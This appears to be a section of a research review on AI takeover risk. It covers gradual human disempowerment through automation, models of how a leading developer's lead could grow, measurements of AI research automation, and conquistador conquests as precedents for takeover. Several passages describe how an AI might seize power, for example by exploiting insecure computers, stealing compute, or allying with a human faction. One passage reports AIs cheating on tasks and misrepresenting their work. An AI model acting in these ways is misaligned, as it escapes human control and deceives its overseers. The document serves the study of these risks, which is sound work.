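The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a related argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, forming a "production web" that can operate without anyone outside it. People enjoy cheap goods and generous redundancy payments, so they find it hard to show that anything is wrong. By the time they are sure, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

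Critch retells the story, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers and then with banks automating to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. He thinks fixing or shutting down one AI or company might likewise change little while competition still rewards whoever automates most.

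Christiano objected that the companies in the story weren't aligned with their owners to begin with. An AI chief executive trying to help its shareholders could compete just as hard and then give them the proceeds. If oxygen were running short, it would tell the board and work on securing some. He asked at what point an aligned firm would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests.

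Critch replied that the board would loosen its own control. At first the AI checks its decisions with the directors, but this slows the company down, so they tell it to act alone. It might warn them that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead because their rivals are doing the same, even though every board wishes the others would stop. Christiano answered that an AI keeping its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

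They also disagreed about how much it costs to preserve human values under competition. Christiano imagined a world where the average saver invests 99% of their income, while someone who spends more on human needs invests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. On the simple assumption that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income invested, the fall is even smaller. The person's wealth grows by a factor of

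10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900,

which leaves them with about 69% of their original share. Critch agreed that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when a culture that cared only about efficiency might gain small advantages that its rivals felt forced to copy, each too small to alarm their leaders.

Carl Shulman thought that leaders with honest AI advisers would hear about the danger in time to force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about 40% of the world's output, and he thought such powers were willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent human extinction. One commenter suggested that honest advisers might still be wrong. They might sincerely recommend automatic retaliation as the safest military policy, and so start a war too fast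 for anyone to stop. Shulman expected any AI that leaders trusted with such weapons to forecast that risk better.

Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step this century until humanity died out, compared with about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. By 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out as a result, according to a statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote.

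This dispute is partly about the word "aligned". Critch's AI follows the board's instructions and warns the board of the consequences, which seems to fit the ordinary meaning of intent alignment. The rest of the dispute is about whether people would stop once their AIs had warned them. Christiano and Shulman seem right that extinction is hard to reach this way, because boards and governments would have to ignore honest advice that they were about to die. Their argument is less reassuring if people would lose influence but still live well, because leaders would then have much less reason to act on the warning.

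### Davidson's objections

The researcher Tom Davidson makes a similar point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers solved alignment, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

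Davidson's main reason is that humans would still own the machines. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AIs did earn wages, competition among easily copied AIs would push those wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax what was left. Most people might lose their influence, but the owners and political leaders would keep theirs. He can't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power, given that they would have truthful superintelligent advisers and only a few rivals to negotiate with.

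Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century, but the King now has little say in how much they collect or where the money goes. Kulveit expects a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution, so the people nominally in charge would just approve the AIs' decisions. If the AIs served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

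Another reader thought the history of the monarchy supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. That looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a quiet, gradual loss of power. The example still shows that someone can keep a title and a palace without much power, but it is weak evidence that rulers lose power without a fight.

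Kulveit also pointed out that people who live off investments depend on the state to protect their property. Davidson asked why they would depend on the state more than people do today. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AIs were well aligned, keeping humans in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. This is a reasonable point about how well the decisions would turn out, but people could do very well under such AIs and still be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. And if the AIs' values turned out to be slightly wrong, people would need some way to take the decisions back.

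Davidson's other main objection is that people could respond to problems as they appear. A gradual process gives them years to study what is going wrong, with AI to help, whereas a takeover might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for that long. Companies could set millions of AIs to work on alignment, and these would probably either solve the problem or sabotage the work. If they sabotaged it, the danger would be the familiar one of AIs that seek power.

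One co-author replied that developers might know how to align an AI but not do it, because safety would cost too much for a company with close competitors. The plan to respond later also assumes that people will still be able to respond. In the farmland example, voters notice the problem only after they have lost most of their leverage.

Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AIs that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned either. In this scenario, people have to use these AIs to compete, even though the AIs divert over 99% of the resources they handle to worthless ends. People also prefer AIs that flatter them, and come to believe there is nothing wrong with the arrangement. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

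His objections are strongest against the claim that *all* humans would lose power. He expects a small group to keep it, so everyone else has little reason to be reassured by them.

### Backlash and evidence from 2026

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as profits paying for lobbying, but no feedback that slows it down. Jedlička thinks it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and expects people's fears about AI to cause upheaval even before the most advanced systems arrive.

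This seems a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail. Whether it would fail probably depends on timing, since a strike or mass protest is much more powerful while employers and governments still need the people taking part.

There is little evidence about whether the process has begun. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) proposes that institutions treat human deliberation as a cost, delegate more to AI, and then find that people have lost the skills to challenge it. Nobody has yet tested this theory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models, and whether relying on them distorts users' beliefs or leads them to act on values that aren't their own. It suggests that workers will compete with people using AI before they compete with AI alone. If people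 using AI work faster but express different values from people working unaided, the values behind important work could shift while humans still hold the jobs.

A distorted conversation falls far short of a society that people can't steer, and researchers haven't agreed how to measure that loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI, gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Labour's share had been stable for over a century when they wrote, so their argument rests on a prediction about AI rather than on a decline already visible in that figure.

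### Can disempowerment be easy if takeover is hard?

Good security and strong rival AIs make it hard for one AI to seize power, but they don't stop people from handing decisions over to AIs. A world with several powerful AIs might even make gradual disempowerment easier while making takeover harder. Other AIs would be able to resist one that tried to seize power, but competition would push companies to automate.

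It is less clear that disempowerment could be both easy and permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. If the AIs were obedient and would lose a fight, people could in principle vote to take back control of their decisions, though other people might stop them. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the automated companies without fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

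Handing over control gradually could also make takeover easier. Karnofsky's AIs had to find money, buildings and weapons before they could resist being switched off, whereas AIs that already ran the banks, power stations and police would have most of what they needed. A society whose AIs were far from able to take over could therefore make takeover possible just by delegating more to them, even if no AI became more capable.

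## How far a leading developer pulls ahead, in models and in measurements

Other AIs can help people resist a takeover only if they are not too far behind the AI that attempts it. A gap of a few months between leading developers matters more the faster AI improves. So far progress has been rapid but fairly steady. If AIs took over AI research, progress could speed up so much that a rival still only a few months behind would be much weaker than the leader.

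### How a four-month lead could grow

Researchers usually study this with a model from the economics of innovation. In its simplest form, the level of AI software, S, depends on all the research done so far, R:

S = R^r

S could stand for the number of AI workers that a developer can run on a fixed set of computers. The exponent r measures how strongly S grows as research accumulates. Doubling total research multiplies S by about 2.8 if r is 1.5, and by about 1.6 if r is 0.7.

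Suppose AIs do all the research, so that the pace of research is proportional to S. To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, which gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes four months, the next three take about 3.2, 2.5 and 2 months, and the doubling that starts after fourteen and a half months takes only one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so a first doubling of four months is followed by doublings of about 5.4, 7.2 and 9.8 months. AI still improves, but more and more slowly, even though AIs are doing all the work.

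If software quality doubles every four months, a rival following the leader's path four months behind is one doubling behind, and the leader's software is twice as good. If progress speeds up and then settles at one doubling a month, the same lag is four doublings, and the leader's software is sixteen times as good. If doublings instead slow to one every 9.8 months, the leader's software is only about a third better.

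The rival in this example still reaches every level four months after the leader, so if the leader hit a limit, the rival would catch up four months later. A very large gap might therefore be brief, and a leader that wanted to exploit it would have to act before it closed. Nobody knows whether software sixteen times as good would be enough to take control, but that advantage would make it harder for the rival's AIs to keep the leader's AIs in check.

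### What the evidence says about r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) applies a fuller version of this model to AI. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper takes its values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

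Averaging over the three areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly how long better software has been taking to halve the computing needed to train an AI to a given level. After about 17 months of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. On the same figures, a rival four months behind would begin slightly less than one doubling behind the leader and end up between four and five behind.

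These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1, and in one it goes down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude measure. Their data also come from years when companies were buying computers very quickly. Some of the progress that looks like a result of research may have depended on the extra computers, in which case r is lower than it seems. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, and including these could raise r.

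The 17-month figure also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the speed, because people duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the speed and r stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. That delay is modest, so whether r is above 1 at all matters more.

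### Why progress can't speed up for ever

The simple model with r = 1.5 predicts infinitely good software after about nineteen months, because each doubling takes less time than the last and the times add up to a finite total. Nobody expects this to happen. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much the prediction depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design a successor, and the developer has to train that successor before it can design the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

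If each generation takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, only a limited number fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the AI can't become infinitely capable within the year, however large the improvements are. But if generations keep getting shorter fast enough, infinitely many fit into the year, and even a small fixed improvement from each adds up to infinite capability.

An early example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Imagine that AIs take over the job of doubling the speed of computers, and that they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the AIs are then twice as fast and do the next in one year, then half a year, and so on:

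2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. But if a new generation of chips always took at least six months to manufacture, the time per doubling would stop shrinking at the third step, and speed would double every six months from then on. Even if each generation took less time than the last, the total time could still grow without limit. This would happen if the generations took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and there would then be no date by which infinitely many doublings had happened.

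Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it instructions and tools, but these would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop and use, and new kinds of chipmaking machine can take decades. He therefore suggests that progress in an intelligence explosion might speed up as AIs replaced human researchers, settle at a much faster but steady rate once the generation time stopped falling, and then level off as the AIs approached some limit.

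This makes an infinitely steep explosion less likely, but it doesn't keep leads small. If each generation took three months and was ten times as good as the last, a rival four months behind would be one or two generations behind, and its AI would be ten or a hundred times worse. Ord warns that AI-driven research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. The rival would catch up in the final phase, if it could still compete. Larger jumps between models would also give people fewer chances to learn from AIs of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith hopes to use for safety work.

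### What could hold AI research back

Chan and colleagues discuss four kinds of friction, including diminishing returns, which r measures, and a shortage of computing power or data. Researchers have to test their ideas, and if tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether tests must grow this much. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, but some ideas that work at small scale may fail at large scale.

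The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded. This works well when a computer can check the answer quickly. AI research has many such tasks, but checking an answer in biology may require a slow and expensive experiment.

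The third friction is that some tasks may be hard to automate. If AIs did nearly everything in minutes but a person still had to spend a week on the rest, the whole job would still take about a week. A theoretical study by Tom Davidson and others found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could still produce an explosion, but nobody has good data on which tasks would be left for people.

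Finally, some steps take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to reach the same level with less computing, but there is no direct evidence of how much either approach could help.

Not all of these limits would keep a leader and its rivals close together. If computing power limits research, the company with the most computers can run the most experiments, and a rival with equally good ideas could take years to build enough data centres to match it. If the limit is the length of a training run, it applies to everyone, and buying more computers may do little to help the leader.

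Frictions currently seem to outweigh the feedback loops by which better AI leads to more AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models these loops. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the strengths of all the links in a loop. The paper's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they appear to be getting stronger.

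This is compatible with r being well above 1, because r describes what would happen once AIs did all the research. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 1.5. Under full automation, making AI 10% better speeds up research by 10%, and the loop has a strength of 1.5. If people still do much of the work, making AI 10% better might speed up research by only 5%. The strength is then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Because this is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration dies out. A modest increase in automation could take the strength above 1, which in this example would happen once a 10% improvement in AI sped up research by about 7%.

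Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching this threshold. But they rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

### Could somebody invent a much cheaper kind of AI?

So far the leader has been a large company improving today's kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns like the brain, expects a very different leader. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover another kind of learning algorithm that can. He guesses this is 5 to 25 years away.

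Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its basic design must be simple enough to fit in our genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared it for. He concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that companies are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

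He thinks an AI with this core could learn from scratch to human level on roughly a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. Before then, it would look like an obscure research project. Once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 more person-years, compared with the millions he attributes to the scenario *AI 2027*. In calendar time, that means two years at most and possibly almost none, since a single training run might pass both milestones.

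If this is right, the lead would be enormous and would open with almost no warning. The developers might not even release the AI before it became superintelligent. Byrnes expects that such an AI would almost inevitably have a decisive strategic advantage, because it could suddenly exploit a huge number of opportunities that weaker minds had missed, such as badly secured computers, profitable trades and people who are easy to manipulate. Releasing weaker AIs first would use up some of these opportunities, but he thinks a superintelligence would find many more. There would also be little time for Carlsmith's plan of using AIs to make the world safer, because by the time the new AIs could help with alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be easier for them.

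This does not depend on AI improving itself. The research would go quickly because little of it would be left to do, and r and the generation time would matter much less.

An obvious objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found such an algorithm. Byrnes admits that hugely profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier, but he argues that it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also points out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that good ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that a discovery would lead to superintelligence within two years.

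A reader of the post made a strong case that it wouldn't. The first versions of the new algorithm would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts. Someone with a large data centre would run such a version long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reader expected it to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before that. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with language models, or train it partly on human examples, so that it became useful sooner and improved more smoothly.

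The reader doubted that a simple core would lead to quick progress. The core of modern language models can be explained in about thirty pages, but researchers still took years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from ordinary human level to better than the best human. Byrnes uses AlphaZero, which taught itself to play, as an example of how easy it is to go past human level once a system can reach that level by itself. The reader estimated that even a program like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's.

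Byrnes asks what the bottleneck would be, since any easy improvement would already have been made. The reader answers that making an algorithm efficient takes time, which seems reasonable and fits how AI has developed so far. This is less reassuring if the algorithm needs as little computing as Byrnes expects, because a company with a large data centre that had been using only a handful of chips could increase its computing 300-fold in an afternoon.

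It is also unclear how long the lead would last. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such an AI once they know how, so rivals could catch up very quickly. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep the method secret, or its AI would have to act before rivals caught up. Byrnes thinks the AI might do this, because an AI that steals some computers becomes better at stealing more. He says a group well ahead of the rest might use some of its lead for careful testing, but he expects this to delay things by months at best.

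### Leads that grow through money

A leader could also pull away by earning more than its rivals from using AI and spending the money on more computers, even if AI doesn't improve itself and nobody finds a new algorithm. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models this as a contest between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

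The model follows the gaps between the blocs in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. The technology gap changes according to

growth of the gap = head start + λ × (technology gap) + β × (gap in AI use).

The head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades. If λ is negative, the gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader's technology. If λ is positive, the leader's better AI helps it make still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. Better technology in turn leads to wider use, unless the leader runs short of hardware. Higher income pays for more hardware.

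Since nobody knows most of these values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran thousands of simulations. In about 20% of them, the forces closing the gap were strong enough to bring the blocs back towards equality. In another 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the gap was in principle self-reinforcing but grew so slowly that after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

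These percentages depend on the range assumed for λ, so they should not be read as the chances of each outcome. λ was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, which made the technology gap self-reinforcing from the start in five-eighths of the simulations. The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on assumptions, including that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speedup remains after the follower copies the leader. If copying were more effective, large leads would be rarer.

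Of the 2,024 simulations in which the leader became a hundred times richer, all but 82 had a positive λ. In nearly all of those 82, the leader earned more, bought more hardware, used AI more widely and learned from using it, which let it earn still more. So money alone can produce an extreme lead in this model, but it rarely does so within twenty years.

The cause of the lead also affects whether the follower can stop it from growing. Sytsma reran the simulations that led to a hundredfold gap, letting the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. The strongest response, which included cutting off the leader's supply of advanced chips and slowing its technology, prevented a hundredfold gap within twenty years in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion. In cases with an intelligence explosion, it succeeded only 12% of the time, though acting earlier helped.

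Even with an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open. This is far slower than the timetable that Chan and colleagues calculate, partly because an economy has to put AI to use before it grows richer. The faster timetable may matter more for a takeover, since an AI might not need its country to be rich to break into other people's computers. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, works reliably and stays under control, and doesn't claim that the richer bloc could force the other to obey. The report also cites Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if technology progressed slowly and continuously.

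### How large the lead is now

Measurements can show which of these models the present resembles. One useful measurement compares closed AI models, which companies run on their own computers, with open ones, which anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson that puts the best open models four months behind the best closed ones. That is close to the first case in the worked example, where a four-month lag is about one doubling.

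This lag matters for takeover because it limits how far behind the rest of the world's defences need to be. A hospital or a small country that wanted to defend itself with AI could run a model about as good as the best closed model of four months earlier, if it had the computers. Attackers could too. The gap between the leading company and its closest competitor might be smaller, since that competitor may also keep its models closed.

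Researchers often measure a lead in test scores, but it can be hard to know what a difference in scores means. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point advantage means about a hundred to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a graph of scores can't by itself show whether AI progress is accelerating.

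Measuring a lead in months avoids this problem, because people can agree on when a rival matched the leader's old score even if they disagree about the scale. But it doesn't show how much more the leader can do in the meantime, which a takeover would depend on. As the growth model shows, a lead could stay at four months while becoming much more dangerous.

The organisation METR uses a measure closer to practical ability, called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues point out that if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete research projects that would take a skilled person several months.

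Ord cautions against treating an AI's time horizon as a measure of its intelligence. The time horizon depends on how long the AI can work without making a serious mistake. An AI that stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in METR's test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas. The test also has no tasks longer than 16 hours, so it can't reliably measure the systems whose time horizons matter most.

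### How much research AIs already do

AI companies can measure more directly how far they have automated their own research, and Chan and colleagues report several of these figures. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI carried out on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI. Google says that almost all its work that involves writing code or coming up with research ideas uses AI, though to differing degrees.

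These numbers are rising very quickly, but they don't translate directly into faster progress. If AI instantly did tasks that used to fill 26% of a research team's time, the team would finish its work about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. If AI instantly did 80% of the work, the team could be five times as fast, but writing 80% of the code isn't the same as doing 80% of the work, because somebody still has to decide what to write, check it and run the experiments. An estimate made this way could also be too low, since AI can do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

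Some evidence suggests that AIs can do the harder parts of research. They have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety problem, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main conference.

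But AIs sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails to fix some faulty research code that experienced researchers can fix in hours or days. An AI that does well on tests also may not make people more productive. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that human developers would reject many AI-written software changes that had passed an automated test.

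The companies also choose different things to measure and different ways to measure them, so it is hard to tell which is furthest ahead. They have reasons to exaggerate, because investors like to hear that a company is automating its own research. They also have reasons to say little, because details could help competitors or alarm governments. Anthropic's figures are more useful as evidence that its own automation is increasing than as a measure of its lead over the others.

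### What public scores miss

Public tests cover only the models that companies let outsiders use. A company normally uses a new model internally first, and it might keep its best model private if it were more valuable for research than for sale. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing. The leader's public models might then appear only as capable as its rivals' while its private ones were pulling ahead.

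Test scores also leave out how many copies of a model a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of words, per day. In one test of research ability, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. If future AIs were as good as top researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of

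10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 20 million researchers.

The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Karnofsky's argument about huge populations of AIs depends on this number, and even the low estimate of 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ now.

A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the computing power could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. The two companies' models would get the same scores on every test of a single copy, but the leader would have 20 million workers and the rival 2 million. Both would be using much of their computing power to serve customers, so the gap would also depend on how much of that power each was willing to divert to research. A company that thought it was close to an intelligence explosion might decide that research was worth more than the lost sales.

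Governments could learn more by requiring companies to report data on their AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting data on how much of the research AIs do and how each company divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also suggest putting independent auditors inside some companies. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the later training in which models learn from checking their own answers. If those times began to fall quickly, a four-month lead could soon be a much bigger advantage than it is now.

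## Historical conquests and nuclear deterrence as evidence

Past conflicts in which one side had a known advantage are one source of evidence on whether a lead would be enough to take control. Small forces with fairly modest advantages have sometimes overthrown empires, but nuclear weapons have let weaker countries hold out against much stronger ones.

### Three small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests that began within thirty years of each other. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, acknowledged when he wrote the post that he is not a historian.

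| | Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting force | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 men, with more support from home |
| Opponents | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | Several rich states, some with more cannons than he had |
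| Local disorder | Cities that resented Aztec rule, and later smallpox | A civil war and an epidemic | Local conflicts, but no civil war or epidemic |
| Result | The fall of the Aztec capital | Spanish rule, complete only in 1572 | Control of important ports, but not of whole countries |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. He then had to march to the coast to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He won and recruited the survivors. When he returned, the city rose against him and he escaped with heavy losses. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city.

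Pizarro promised the Inca emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. The Spaniards later ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it, and then going home. They would have known Mexico far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered it. He thinks the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had practice. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building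 forts around Africa for more than a century.

If Kokotajlo is right, an AI might not need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything. It could advise one human faction, help it win, and end up in charge of it. It might also need to be only somewhat better than other AIs. But the importance of practice complicates the comparison, because no AI has ever taken over a country, while governments have long experience of wars, coups and spies. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this.

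### What the historians dispute

Some readers objected that disease, rather than technology or cunning, defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and Cortés had already ruled through the captive emperor for months before it arrived. Kokotajlo came to think that Cortés would have had at least a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. Even a 10% chance is enough to support his conclusion, which is only that small forces occasionally win.

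An epidemic can't explain Afonso's success, and Kokotajlo relies on this when he plays down the role of disease. But Afonso also gained the least control, since he wanted ports rather than empires.

In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires, as writers have done for centuries. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians reviewed, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region, in which groups such as the Tlaxcalans found the Spaniards useful for their own purposes. Another, Matthew Restall, argues that the Spanish conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. Alan Covey's history of the Incas describes them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

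The title of Dyck's essay refers to William Prescott, a nineteenth-century historian whose followers told the story of the conquest as one of brave, clever and technologically advanced Europeans. Kokotajlo read Prescott's history, among other books, before deciding that his own original claims were correct, so his reassessment is weaker evidence than it seems, at least on the question of who did the conquering.

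On the newer account, a huge coalition defeated the empire, and the 500 Spaniards in it ended up dominant and broke their treaties with their partners. This is still a worrying precedent, because an AI could also join a human conflict as a useful ally. But it is poor evidence about how an AI would do against people united against it.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases. He predicted from the first two that there would be a third, and then found Afonso. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he hasn't left out a long list of failures against similar opponents. But he chose a wave of expansion famous for succeeding. One critic pointed out that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who were less centralised, and the Portuguese achieved almost nothing in China or Japan. The cases can show that a modest advantage is sometimes enough, but not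 how often.

Both sides in these wars were human, and neither was more intelligent than the other, so we can't use the wars to estimate what a difference in intelligence would do. Greater intelligence might help an AI much more than steel helped Cortés. But Cortés landed with soldiers who could seize a palace, and an AI running on a rented server would have to find soldiers first.

### Would a lead of a few years be enough?

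The conquistadors' opponents had developed separately from Europe for thousands of years, or at least had little experience of European tactics. The gaps between AI developers are much smaller. An earlier post, Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), argues that a small lead in time could still be decisive, even if AI improved without sudden jumps.

The argument starts from Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage that 30 years gave then. If it becomes 100 times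 as fast, 0.3 years should be enough, which is slightly less than the present gap between the best closed and open models. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could take over the world in this way at 30% or more.

Comparing armies from different eras leaves out their supplies. Kokotajlo imagines the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910, but a reader replied that its tanks would soon have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have produced enough. An AI with weapon designs decades ahead of their time might likewise have to wait for someone to build the factories to make them.

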